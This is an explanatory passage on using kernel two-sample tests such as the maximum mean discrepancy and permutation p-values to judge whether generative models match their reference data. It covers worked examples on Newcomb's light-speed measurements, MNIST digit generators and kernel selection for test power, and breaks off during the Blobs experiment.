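# Two-sample tests for judging whether a generative model matches its reference data

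## How a two-sample test judges a generative model

A two-sample test is a statistical procedure for deciding whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same probability distribution. Statisticians have used such tests for more than a century, for instance to compare patients on a drug with patients on a placebo. A generative model, or generator, learns from a collection of examples and produces new ones meant to resemble them, such as faces, handwritten digits, paragraphs of text or simulated readings from a particle detector. Machine-learning researchers now use two-sample tests to judge how good the resemblance is. The test compares a batch of the model's output with a batch of real data, known as the reference sample, and returns a p-value, which is small when the two batches differ by more than chance would readily explain.

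If a generator has learned the distribution of the real data, a set of its samples should be indistinguishable from a set of real ones. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) credit the statistician George Box with pioneering this kind of check in 1980. Researchers now apply it to neural networks.

### Why samples are often all one has

A more direct way to grade a model would be to calculate the likelihood of the real data, which is the probability the model assigns to it (or the probability density, for continuous data such as pixel brightness). *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues, 2024) lists normalizing flows, autoregressive models and diffusion models among those that allow this calculation. Other models, including generative adversarial networks and many scientific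 simulators, define the likelihood only implicitly, which means we can draw samples from them but can't calculate how probable a given sample was.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an output such as an image. The discriminator learns to distinguish real images from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies. Training alternates between the two networks. It produces a generator that can create samples, but no formula for the probability of a particular image.

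One workaround is to draw many samples, centre a small bell curve on each, and treat the sum of the curves as an estimate of the model's density, called a Parzen window estimate. *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) showed that this method can score a crude model above the true distribution, which makes it unsuitable for grading models. On MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, samples from the true distribution scored 243 nats, the unit for likelihoods on a natural-logarithm scale, while samples from a crude model built by k-means clustering scored 313.

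A model can have a high exact likelihood and still produce mostly bad samples. Theis and colleagues imagine a model that emits white noise 99% of the time and draws from an excellent model the remaining 1%. Its log-likelihood per image is lower than the excellent model's by at most log 100, about 4.6 nats. This is a small difference, since the gaps between models on 32-by-32 colour images can be thousands of nats.

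Looking at the samples takes little effort, and Bischoff and colleagues recommend it as a first check. But it gives no error rate, and Sutherland, Tung and colleagues (2016) point out in *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* that a model may pass because each image looks plausible, even if the model produces too little variety or the right shapes in the wrong proportions. A two-sample test compares the whole generated batch with the whole reference batch.

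### The procedure

The core procedure, as Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe it, is to choose a significance level, compute a statistic and its p-value, and make a decision. Testing a generator also requires some preparation.

1. Set aside a reference sample that played no part in training the model.
2. Draw a fresh sample from the generator and keep all of it. Throwing out the ugly images first amounts to testing a different model.
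3. State the null hypothesis, the claim under test: that the generated and reference samples come from the same distribution. Fix a significance level at the same time, often 0.05.
4. Compute a test statistic, a number that tends to be larger when the two distributions differ more.
5. Find the p-value, which is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a statistic at least as large as the one observed.
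6. Reject the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below the significance level.

Held-out data, which are not used in training, guard against memorisation. Theis and colleagues observe that a lookup table of training images produces convincing pictures but gives poor likelihood to anything outside the table. Its output would look very good if compared with those same training images. Stone (2026) built a toy version of the problem in *PTED*, a paper that introduces a software package for two-sample testing. The model consisted of narrow bell curves, one on each of 256 training points in the plane. As the curves shrank towards exact copies of the training points, the most common kernel test did not reject the model, because the usual form of the test rejects only when the samples are too far apart. A two-sided test on a closely related statistic did reject it, because that test also rejects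 when the samples are suspiciously close.

The decision in step 6 can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm, or type I error, is rejecting when the two distributions are the same. A miss, or type II error, is failing to reject when they differ. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects when the distributions differ, which is one minus the probability of a miss. The experimenter sets the false-alarm rate directly by choosing the significance level, but power depends on how different the distributions are, how many samples there are, and how well the statistic detects the particular difference.

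A weak test is a bigger problem when judging a generator than when testing a drug. A drug company hopes to reject the null hypothesis of no effect, so a weak test works against it. The null hypothesis for a generator is that its output matches the reference data, which its builder hopes is not rejected, so a weak test makes the model look better than it is.

### Kernels and the maximum mean discrepancy

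Classical test statistics work best on single numbers. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, for example, is the largest gap between two cumulative distribution curves. An MNIST digit is an image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers, and such images have no natural order in which to accumulate them. Kernel methods don't need an order because they work only with pairs of points.

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two data points are. For plain numbers, the Gaussian kernel is exp(−(x − y)²/2σ²). It equals 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they separate. The constant σ, the bandwidth, sets how far apart two points can lie and still count as similar. For images, the squared difference becomes the squared distance between the two lists of pixel values.

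From a kernel, Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, built a distance between distributions, the maximum mean discrepancy or MMD. Take a class of smooth functions tied to the kernel, and search it for the function whose average under one distribution p most exceeds its average under the other, q. The largest gap is the MMD, and the function that attains it is the witness function. The search sounds laborious, but it has an exact solution. The kernel turns each distribution into a single point in an abstract space, its average similarity profile, and the MMD is the straight-line distance between the two points. Squaring that distance and multiplying out gives three averages:

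MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are independent draws from p, y and y′ are independent draws from q, and E denotes an average over such draws. The quantity is the average similarity within p plus the average similarity within q, minus twice the average similarity between p and q. If p and q are the same, the terms cancel and the result is zero.

Given a sample X of size m and a sample Y of size n, the estimate of the squared MMD is the mean of k over all distinct pairs within X, plus the mean of k over all distinct pairs within Y, minus twice the mean of k over all m × n cross pairs. No point is paired with itself, because the Gaussian kernel of a point with itself is always 1, and including those values would push the estimate up. Leaving them out makes the estimate unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it averages to the true squared MMD. When the distributions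 agree, the true value is zero, so the estimate must sometimes be negative, and a negative value is not a sign of a bug.

The kernel determines which differences the MMD can detect. With a polynomial kernel of degree two, the MMD between two distributions with the same mean and variance is zero, even if one has much heavier tails. With a *characteristic* kernel, the MMD is zero if and only if the two distributions are identical. The Gaussian kernel and the Laplace kernel, which decays with distance instead of squared distance, are both characteristic. Gretton and colleagues show that tests built on such a kernel are consistent, meaning that for any fixed difference the power approaches 1 as the sample sizes grow.

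Other statistics work in a similar way. The energy distance, which Stone's package uses, is twice the mean distance between pairs with one point from each sample, minus the mean distance between points within each of the two samples. It equals the squared MMD when the kernel is the negative distance between x and y. Another family of tests uses a classifier trained to separate the two samples.

### From statistic to p-value by shuffling labels

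Whether an MMD estimate of 0.3 is large depends on the range of values that turn up when both samples come from the same distribution. That range depends on the distribution, which is unknown. Gretton and colleagues derive thresholds that hold for any distribution, but these are very conservative. With 50 points in each sample and a kernel that never exceeds 1, one of their formulas gives a threshold of about 0.98 for a test at the 0.05 level. When they simulated samples of the same size from a single normal distribution, the estimates stayed at or below roughly 0.1.

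The permutation test, which Ronald Fisher described in 1935, gets a much sharper threshold from the data themselves. It pools the real and generated points, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recomputes the statistic. It repeats this many times. If the null hypothesis is true, all the points come from one distribution, so the actual labelling of points as "real" or "generated" is no more likely than any other to give a large statistic. The p-value is the share of labellings, including the actual one, whose statistic is at least as large as the observed value.

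The permutation test is valid because it counts the actual labelling along with the random shuffles. If b of N shuffles give a statistic at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(N + 1). Many programs have reported b/N instead. With 20 shuffles and a significance level of 0.05, that raises the false-alarm rate to 9.5%, according to the formula in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010). This shortcut can also give a p-value of exactly zero, which is impossible when every possible labelling is counted. With 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes, none of which differs between the groups, about 30 genes would get a p-value of zero.

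*Exact testing with random permutations* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2014) found the earlier proof of the corrected version incomplete and supplied another. The false-alarm rate stays at or below the chosen level for any number of shuffles, as long as the shuffles come from a set closed under combination, meaning that one shuffle followed by another is also in the set. The set of all shuffles qualifies. "Balanced" shuffles, which force each new group to contain equal shares of the old ones, do not qualify and produce too many false alarms. The guarantee otherwise requires only that the points be independent draws, so it holds for digits, proteins or sentences, and for any test statistic.

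### Four points by hand

A small example shows how the test works. Let the real sample be {0, 1} and the generated sample {2, 3}, with the kernel k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/2).

Each sample has one distinct pair of points, which lie 1 apart, so each within-sample mean is exp(−0.5), or 0.6065. The four cross pairs lie 2, 3, 1 and 2 apart. Their similarities are 0.1353, 0.0111, 0.6065 and 0.1353, with a mean of 0.2221. The estimate is 0.6065 + 0.6065 − 2 × 0.2221, or about 0.769.

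Four points can be split into two labelled pairs in 6 ways. Each row below covers two of these splits, because swapping the labels "real" and "generated" changes neither statistic.

| Split of the four points | MMD² estimate | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} against {2, 3} | 0.769 | 2 |
| {0, 3} against {1, 2} | −0.124 | −1 |
| {0, 2} against {1, 3} | −0.645 | −1 |

The actual labelling gives the largest value, as one would hope when the generated and real data do not overlap. But swapping the two labels gives the same value, so 2 of the 6 labellings reach the observed value and the p-value is 2/6, or 0.33. The test therefore does not reject at a significance level of 0.05. If the generated points were 1002 and 1003, the estimate would rise to 1.213, but the p-value would still be 2/6. Using the energy distance would not help, because 6 labellings are too few for the test to reject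 at this level, whatever the statistic.

Phipson and Smyth show that for two groups of equal size and a statistic that ignores which group is which, the number of distinct values is half the number of splits, because every labelling ties with its mirror image. Three points per group allow 20 splits, so the p-value cannot fall below 2/20, or 0.10. Four per group allow 70 splits, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, about 0.029. Four is therefore the smallest equal group size at which the test can reject at the 0.05 level. To do so, the actual labelling must give a more extreme statistic than every other split except its mirror image, since ranking second gives a p-value of 4/70, or 0.057.

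With fewer points the test cannot reject, however bad the model.

This limit on the p-value disappears quickly as both samples grow. With 100 points in each sample there are about 9 × 10⁵⁸ possible splits, so the smallest possible p-value depends instead on the number of random shuffles. With 999 shuffles, it is 0.001. Adding points to only one sample helps less. Stone considers a single point tested against a large sample, where the test reduces to ranking that point by its total distance to the others. Against 128 points, the p-value cannot fall below 1/129, and the power stays bounded no matter how large the second sample becomes.

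### What limits power in larger samples

Even with enough points for a rejection to be possible, a rejection may be unlikely. For the MMD test, Gretton and colleagues show that the smallest detectable distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the total sample size, so detecting a distance half as large takes about four times as many samples.

They also prove that no two-sample test can guarantee a given power at a fixed sample size against every possible difference. In their construction, the generator q picks at random from a fixed table of m² points drawn from the real distribution p. More than 60% of the time, m samples from q contain no repeats, and they are then distributed exactly like m independent draws from p. With samples of 10, a generator that can produce only 100 data points goes undetected most of the time. Enlarging the table pushes the power down towards the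 false-alarm rate. Any guarantee of detection therefore requires an assumption about what kind of difference to expect.

That is why the choice of kernel matters, even though a test with any characteristic kernel will detect a difference given enough samples. Sutherland and colleagues stress that characteristic kernels differ in power at realistic sample sizes. The usual default sets the Gaussian bandwidth to the median distance between points in the pooled data. It often does well, but it fails when the two distributions differ on a scale much finer or coarser than that of the overall variation in the data. Choosing the kernel that gives the largest difference on the same data used for the test would invalidate the false-alarm guarantee, so they choose the kernel on one part of the data and run the test on the other.

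In two of Stone's experiments, the tests surprisingly missed faults that a person would see at once on a plot. In the first, with data in the plane, the bell curves were made far too wide, so the model's output was a blur over the two crescents it should have matched. The MMD test, the energy-distance test and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test all failed to reject. In the second, the generated samples matched a normal distribution except for a single extreme outlier, and no test rejected, however far out Stone placed it. Every reshuffle puts the outlier in one group or the other, so it inflates the shuffled statistics as much as the observed one. The real distribution might also have a rare, remote cluster that the reference sample happened to miss.

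### How to read the p-value

The most common misreading of a p-value is that it is the probability that the null hypothesis is true, so that p = 0.04 becomes "a 4% chance that the model is right". A p-value measures how unusual the data would be if the null hypothesis were true, so it can't also be the probability that the hypothesis is true. In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), the American Statistical Association warned against this misreading and others, but they persist. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found such misreadings in every group, including researchers and statistics teachers.

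A p-value does not measure the size of a difference. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) give the example of two trials that find the same difference of 3 between treatment groups. The trial with a standard error of 2 has a p-value of 0.13, and the one with a standard error of 1 has a p-value of 0.003. They also describe two trials with the same p-value, 0.003, in which one difference is four times the other. A generator tested on a huge sample may therefore get a tiny p-value because of a flaw no user would notice, while a small sample may give a large p-value even when the flaw is gross. The MMD estimate is a better guide to the size of the difference, though its units depend on the kernel.

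A small p-value also doesn't show which assumption failed. Greenland and colleagues stress that the calculation tests every assumption behind it, including those about how people collected and selected the data. If the real photographs went through one kind of image compression and the generated ones through another, a good test will reject, even if the generator is not at fault.

Failing to reject the null hypothesis does not show that the model matches its reference data. In the four-point example, two samples with no overlap gave p = 0.33. Greenland and colleagues note that data compatible with the null hypothesis are also compatible with many other hypotheses, and that noise can hide even a large effect in a small study. If two teams independently test the same flawed model with 80% power, both will reject it in 64% of cases, and exactly one will reject it in 32% of cases.

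## Light-speed measurements and early digit generators

A small p-value indicates that something is wrong with a generator, but not what. In *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests*, Lloyd and Ghahramani (2015) used the MMD test to identify the problem. They applied it to nineteenth-century measurements of the speed of light, then to two kinds of neural network that generate handwritten digits. They call this model criticism, a term from George Box.

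### Box's two kinds of inference

Box distinguished estimation from criticism in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980) and again in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (1982). In estimation, a scientist takes a model as given and works out what the data imply about its unknown parameters. In criticism, the scientist checks whether the model could plausibly have produced the data.

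A model in Box's sense includes a prior, a distribution that expresses what the analyst believes about the parameters before seeing any data. Averaging the model's predictions over the prior gives the predictive distribution, which shows how often each possible result should occur if every assumption holds. In Box's example, an analyst expects about 20% of trials to succeed, as confidently as if 20 earlier trials had shown it, and then runs 10 new ones. Three successes would give no reason to doubt the model, but eight would, because the predictive distribution gives a probability of only 0.0013 to results at least that improbable. Estimating the success rate with Bayes' theorem would not reveal this conflict, because it would combine the expected 20% and the observed 80% into an estimate of 40%, which is far from both.

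Box also explained why comparing a few candidate models can't replace criticism. Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. The third looks safe, but a fourth model that nobody thought of might be a thousand times more probable than all three together. Checking the data against the third model's predictions could expose the problem without anyone having to specify the fourth.

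### Three null hypotheses for one set of measurements

In 1882 the astronomer Simon Newcomb timed light over 7,442 metres. *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk, 2005) describes the 66 results, which Newcomb recorded as deviations from 24,800 nanoseconds. Sixty-four of them form a fairly symmetric distribution between 16 and 40, and the other two are −2 and −44. On this scale, the accepted speed of light corresponds to 33.0.

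A normal distribution fitted to all 66 values has a mean of 26.2 and a standard deviation of 10.7. Lloyd and Ghahramani distinguish three claims that one could test about such a model:

- *Some member of the model class made the data.* Here that means some normal distribution, whatever its mean and spread. Classical goodness-of-fit tests work this way, and they need a statistic that behaves the same for every member of the class.
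- *The prior predictive distribution made the data.* This is Box's check, and it puts the analyst's prior on trial along with the normal curve.
- *This fitted model made the data.* If the fit is a single best set of parameter values, the result is a plug-in p-value. If the analyst instead averages over the posterior, the distribution of the parameters after seeing the data, it is a posterior predictive p-value. Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, worked out the posterior version in detail.

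For a large neural network, testing the whole model class would be nearly useless, because the weights can be set to produce so many distributions that hardly any data set could rule them all out. The prior predictive distribution is also of little interest, since few people have real beliefs about individual weights. Users of a trained network want to know whether that network, with its particular weights, reproduces the distribution it learned from. This hypothesis is also the easiest to test, because it requires only samples from the network and a two-sample test.

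When an analyst uses the same data to fit a model and to test it, fitting pulls the model towards the data, so p-values cluster around 0.5 and rejections become rare. Hjort and colleagues give an example with ten measurements and a vague prior, where a check on the average gives a p-value very close to 0.5 for almost any observed average. To correct this, they propose simulating many data sets from the prior and the model, computing the p-value for each, and reporting the share that are no larger than the observed one.

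Gelman (2013), in *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values*, defends the uncorrected posterior predictive p-value for some purposes. Suppose the prior is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 100, the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the one measurement is 500. The uncorrected p-value is 0.486, and the corrected one is 3 × 10⁻⁷. The prior was badly wrong, but the fitted model is centred on 499.95, and Gelman argues that an alarm would be inappropriate for someone who only wants to use the fit. He also gives an example where the uncorrected check is useless because only 10 of 1,000 values are real and the model fills in the other 990, so the check mostly compares the model with itself.

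A generator tested on its own training data has an advantage, so a rejection is more convincing and a pass is less so. Lloyd and Ghahramani suggest holding out some data to test the model when the claim is about future data.

### The witness function

Older methods of model criticism leave the choice of test statistic to the analyst, and that choice can change the conclusion. A check on the smallest of Newcomb's values rejects the normal model, since 66 draws from the fitted curve would include a value as low as −44 less than once in 500 million attempts. Hjort and colleagues recomputed a check on asymmetry in the middle of the data, using a million simulations, and got a p-value of 0.208. An analyst who did not suspect outliers might have run only the asymmetry check and found no problem with the model.

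The MMD removes some of this burden, because its witness function is already the one in a large class that separates the two distributions most. That function has a simple formula. Let μₚ(x) be the average similarity between a point x and random draws from p, and let μ_q(x) be the same for q. For any function f in the class, the average of f under p equals the inner product of f and μₚ, where an inner product is the analogue for functions of the dot product of two arrows. The gap between the averages of f under p and q is therefore the inner product of f and μₚ − μ_q. Among arrows of a fixed length, the one with the largest dot product with a given arrow points the same way. So, up to a scaling factor, the witness function is

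f(x) = μₚ(x) − μ_q(x) = E[k(x, x′)] − E[k(x, y)]

with x′ drawn from p and y from q. To estimate it, take the mean similarity between x and the points of one sample, and subtract the mean similarity between x and the points of the other. With a Gaussian kernel, each mean amounts to a Parzen window estimate, the sum of small bell curves described earlier, apart from a constant factor. The witness function is the difference between two estimated densities.

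In their experiments, Lloyd and Ghahramani compute the witness function as model minus data, so peaks show where the model produces too much and troughs show where it produces too little. In the earlier four-point example, with real points at 0 and 1 and generated points at 2 and 3, the function is about 0.73 at 3, zero at 1.5 and about −0.73 at 0.

### What the test found in Newcomb's data

Lloyd and Ghahramani fitted a normal distribution to the 66 light-speed measurements, drew 1,000 points from it and ran the test with a Gaussian kernel. They estimated the null distribution from 1,000 bootstrap replicates, a resampling method closely related to shuffling labels. The p-value was below 0.001. The witness function had a trough in the centre of the data and a peak on either side, so the model put too little probability in the middle and too much around it.

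The two outliers explain this shape. Without them the standard deviation of the data is 5.0, so two points out of 66 more than double the width of the fitted curve. Lloyd and Ghahramani conclude that a better model would have heavier tails or would allow for outliers explicitly. Statisticians have long known about such problems in these data. In *Do Robust Estimators Work with Real Data?*, Stigler (1977) compared eleven ways to estimate a central value, using data that included speed-of-light measurements from around 1880. He found that lightly trimming the extremes gave somewhat better estimates than the plain average.

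To show a weakness of the test, Lloyd and Ghahramani then fitted the normal distribution to only the 64 ordinary points and tested it against all 66. The p-value rose to about 0.5, even though the new curve fits the outliers very badly, with −44 about 14 standard deviations below the mean.

The test did not reject because the outliers were too few to stand out from sampling noise. If a share ε of the data lies far from anything the model produces and the rest matches the model perfectly, the difference between the two average similarity profiles is proportional to ε, so the squared MMD is proportional to ε². For a kernel with values between 0 and 1, it is at most 2ε², which is 0.0018 for two points in 66. Lloyd and Ghahramani used a version of the estimate that counts each point's similarity to itself, so it averages above zero even when the null hypothesis is true. With samples of 66 and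 1,000 and a bandwidth equal to the standard deviation of the data, that average is about 0.007. Moving the outliers further away would not make them easier to detect, because their similarity to the other points is already close to zero.

In the first fit, the test detected the distortion that the outliers caused in the curve, not the outliers themselves. Lloyd and Ghahramani say that the Gaussian kernel picks up "dense" discrepancies. They don't regard this as a failure, because a test that can detect too many kinds of difference has little power against any of them.

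### A bad cluster in ten dimensions

Newcomb's data are one-dimensional, so the witness function is easy to plot. Density estimates are much less reliable in many dimensions, and the difference between two poor estimates shows little. Lloyd and Ghahramani therefore reduced the dimension before testing. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most, and kept the first two.

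They generated ten-dimensional data in five clusters, four normal and one from a t-distribution, which has heavier tails. They then fitted a mixture of five normal clusters to these data. On a plot of the first two principal components, one cluster looked different from the rest, but the overlaid points made it hard to judge whether the distributions differed. The test gave p = 0.05, the usual threshold for significance, and the witness function clearly identified the misfitted cluster. When they allowed the model ten normal clusters, which can together imitate a heavy-tailed one, the difference was no longer significant with the amount of data available.

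PCA depends on the data, so it could have distorted the p-value. The experimenters repeated PCA inside every bootstrap replicate to keep the test calibrated.

### Digits that look right

The digit experiments used two kinds of network that predate GANs. A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) has a layer of visible units, one per pixel, and a layer of hidden units, with connections only between the layers. It generates an image by Gibbs sampling, which alternates between updating the two layers many times. A deep belief network has several layers, trained one at a time as a series of RBMs before a final round of tuning. Researchers usually showed what such networks had learned by printing a grid of samples.

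Lloyd and Ghahramani trained an RBM with 500 hidden units on MNIST, adding ten units for the digit's label. To generate a 7, they fixed the label at 7, started from a random training image and ran 1,000 updates. Starting from a real digit should, if anything, favour the model. They drew 3,000 images in total, reduced them to two dimensions and tested each digit class separately against the real digits of that class. The p-value was below 0.001 for all ten classes.

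Lloyd and Ghahramani then searched for the peaks of each witness function and printed the generated digits closest to them. The most obvious fault was that an image labelled 2 and one labelled 3 looked much alike. To rule out one unlucky training run, they trained 1,500 RBMs from different random starting points and took one sample from each. Every class again gave a p-value below 0.001, and the digits at the peaks now included a 0 labelled 7 and a 5 labelled 8. Since the test tends to overlook outliers, they concluded that these were consistent mistakes rather than rare ones.

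Lloyd and Ghahramani found that random samples from these networks looked like digits and that systematic faults were hard to spot by eye. A 0 drawn under the label 7 may be a well-formed 0, so a viewer would not notice the mistake in a grid without labels. The class-by-class comparison also could not reveal that the RBM heavily favoured certain digits when the experimenters left the labels free.

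The deep belief network, with hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units, did somewhat better. Eight classes gave p-values below 0.001, the digit 7 gave 0.010 and the digit 4 gave 0.150, so only the 4s passed at the 0.05 level. If the model were perfect and the tests independent, ten tests at that level would still produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. Dividing the threshold by ten, a common correction, lets the 7s pass too, but the other eight classes still fail.

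The wrong labels had gone, apart from a peculiar-looking 1, but the digits at the witness function's peaks showed a new fault. The 2s, 3s, 7s and 8s looked "ghosted", with strokes that faded in and out. Digits at the troughs, which the network produced too rarely, had no such fading. Lloyd and Ghahramani suggest that errors in the upper layers spread downwards and disturb several pixels at once. They recognised the ghosting by looking at images selected using the witness function.

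They extended the method to regression, where a model predicts an output from an input, by comparing real input–output pairs with pairs whose outputs came from the model. Across 13 time series, linear regression had p-values that rounded to 0.00 on 11. The most flexible of the four methods, which builds its own kernel for each series, misfit four of the series significantly. On a record of solar activity, the witness function for a simpler method had a narrow trough where the real values varied less than the model predicted.

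### Where the method falls short

The test uses only two combinations of each image's 784 pixel values, which discards most of the image. A flaw that leaves those two numbers unchanged, such as a wrong texture along the edges of strokes, cannot affect the p-value. Many different images also fall at nearly the same point in the plane, so a digit printed from a peak is one example from an overcrowded region and may have oddities of its own.

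The kernel is also fixed before the comparison begins. Lloyd and Ghahramani chose the bandwidth whose density estimate best predicted held-out points. This rule favours an accurate density estimate, not sensitivity to differences between model and data. Detecting fine discrepancies requires a narrower kernel, which the rule is not designed to select. Sutherland and colleagues instead optimise the kernel for the power of the test.

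Reviewers for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS complained mainly that *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests* offered little new, but they also raised the choice of kernel. One reviewer called the kernel and its parameters the crucial issue and regretted that the user has to specify them. The reviewer added that how a model is criticized should depend on what it is for. This is a fair point about the digits, because wrong labels would ruin a generator that supplies training images for a classifier, while ghosted strokes might do little harm. In reply, Lloyd and Ghahramani acknowledged that the test is insensitive to outliers and offered to discuss kernels more fully. *A Witness Two-Sample Test* (2021), which develops the witness function into a test of its own, still describes kernel choice as critical to the performance of MMD tests.

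Rare failures are the hardest for this method to detect. Suppose a digit generator ruins one image in a hundred and is otherwise perfect. By the calculation above, the ruined images add at most 0.0002 to the squared MMD. With 3,000 generated and 3,000 real images, and a bandwidth similar to the one assumed for Newcomb's data, the estimate would average about 0.0003 from sampling noise alone. The test could easily pass this generator, although a person looking through 300 of its images would see about three ruined ones.

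## A GAN whose digits passed human inspection

Lloyd and Ghahramani fixed their kernel in advance, and a reviewer called the choice of kernel the crucial issue. Sutherland and colleagues instead searched for the kernel that gives the test the best chance of detecting a difference. They tried this method on a GAN that generates MNIST digits. Paid annotators could barely tell digits from this kind of GAN apart from real ones, but the test rejected the model in all 100 repetitions.

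### The vote on the digits

The GAN's design comes from *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016). One aim was to prevent collapse, in which the generator produces almost the same image whatever random numbers it receives. An ordinary discriminator judges images one at a time, so it cannot penalise a lack of variety. With minibatch discrimination, it also receives a measure of how similar each image is to the others in its batch. The team also tried feature matching, which trains the generator to reproduce the average values that real images produce in one of the discriminator's inner layers. Minibatch discrimination produced convincing digits, while those from feature matching were clearly fake.

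Salimans and colleagues asked paid annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk to tell the convincing generated digits from real ones. The annotators were right in 52.4% of 2,000 votes, where guessing would give 50%. Researchers at the team's own institution could not find any artifacts. In a caption, the team describes the samples as "completely indistinguishable from dataset images".

The vote is weaker evidence for the model than it looks. A score of 52.4% means about 1,048 correct votes. If every vote were an independent guess, 1,048 or more would be correct only about 1.7% of the time, so a test at the 0.05 level rejects the hypothesis that people were guessing. This calculation is rough because votes from the same person are not independent, and Salimans and colleagues do not report how many people voted.

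The result also depends on who is looking and how much they have practised. Salimans and colleagues found that scores changed drastically when they told annotators about their mistakes, because the annotators then learned where to look for flaws. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the annotators classified 78.7% of images correctly, while the researchers got more than 95% right.

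### Choosing a kernel for power

When the generated and real distributions differ, the estimate of the squared MMD still varies from one pair of samples to the next. For large samples it roughly follows a normal curve centred on the true value. The test rejects when the estimate exceeds a threshold, which comes from shuffling the labels. The power is therefore approximately

Φ((MMD² − threshold) / standard deviation)

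where MMD² is the true value, the standard deviation is that of the estimate, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Suppose one kernel gives a squared MMD of 0.020, with a standard deviation of 0.015 and a threshold of 0.010. Its power is Φ(0.67), or 75%. A second kernel gives a squared MMD of 0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.001 and a threshold of 0.002. Its power is Φ(2), or 98%. The second kernel is better, even though its squared MMD is a fifth as large.

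With m points in each sample, the threshold shrinks as 1/m and the standard deviation as 1/√m. In large samples the threshold therefore hardly matters, and the most powerful kernel has the largest ratio of squared MMD to standard deviation. Sutherland and colleagues estimate both quantities from data and adjust the kernel step by step to raise the ratio, using the kind of optimisation that trains neural networks. For smaller samples they propose maximising the whole expression, including the threshold.

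An earlier rule was to pick the kernel with the largest MMD. This ignores the standard deviation, so it can favour kernels that are no better for the test. Multiplying a kernel by ten multiplies the squared MMD, its standard deviation and every shuffled value by ten, so the p-value stays the same. Researchers who used the rule had to cap the kernel's size to stop the MMD growing without limit. Even with a cap, maximising the MMD amounts to minimising the error of a certain kind of classifier, which is not the same as maximising the test's power.

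The ratio comes from *Optimal kernel choice for large-scale two-sample tests* (2012), by Gretton, Sriperumbudur and colleagues. They used a quick estimate of the MMD that suits long streams of data because it compares each point with only a few others, but it is very noisy. Sutherland and colleagues say it often needs about m² points to match the power that the standard estimate has with m, so they worked out the ratio for the standard estimate instead.

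Their published formula for the variance of the MMD estimate had a small bias. Sutherland (2019), in *Unbiased estimators for the variance of MMD estimators*, traced it to products of estimates that shared data points, and gave a corrected formula that takes no longer to compute. The error could have led to a slightly worse kernel, but it could not have caused extra false alarms, because the formula isn't used to compute the p-value.

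Researchers still use the ratio. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) applies it to kernels built from neural networks, and *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) extends it to samples of different sizes. Unequal sample sizes are common when testing generators, because a model can produce far more images than the reference collection contains.

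### Why the kernel needs its own data

A permutation test relies on symmetry between the true labelling and the shuffled ones. Choosing the kernel on the test data breaks this symmetry, because the kernel is optimized to give a large test statistic for the true labelling but not re-optimized for each shuffled one.

The effect is similar to testing ten digit classes at once. An experimenter who tries 20 unrelated kernels on a perfect generator and reports the smallest p-value will reject the generator at the 0.05 level 64% of the time. Tuning hundreds of parameters, such as one per pixel, allows much more freedom than choosing among 20 kernels.

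One remedy is to repeat the whole search for every shuffle, as Lloyd and Ghahramani repeated PCA inside every bootstrap replicate. With 1,000 shuffles, that means optimising the kernel 1,000 more times. Sutherland and colleagues instead split the data, which takes less computation, and used one part to choose the kernel and the other to run the test. If the generator is perfect, the search can only fit noise in the first part, which will not recur in the second. Because the kernel doesn't depend on the points in the test, the false-alarm guarantee holds even if the search finds a poor kernel, though the test then has less power.

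Splitting has a price, because the points that choose the kernel are no longer available for the test, and some later methods avoid it.

Shuffling with a fixed kernel takes comparatively little computation. The test calculates the similarity of every pair of points once, and each shuffle only changes which pairs count as within a sample and which count as between samples. Sutherland and colleagues arranged the calculation so that the processor reads the table of similarities in order. For 2,000 points per sample and 200 shuffles, their program took 12 seconds, compared with 87 to 381 seconds for three other programs.

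### Twenty-five blobs

Sutherland and colleagues checked the method on a problem with a known answer, called Blobs, which Gretton and colleagues had devised in their work on kernel choice. The first distribution is a 5-by-5 grid of round clusters in the plane. Each cluster is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and neighbouring centres are 10 units apart. The second distribution has the same grid, but its clusters are stretched along a diagonal. Within each of these clusters, ε is the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest, so the two distributions are identical when ε is 1.

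Sutherland and colleagues drew 500 points from each distribution, or about 20 per cluster. They computed the MMD, its standard deviation and the test threshold for Gaussian kernels with 30 bandwidths, and repeated this 100 times for each of six values of ε.

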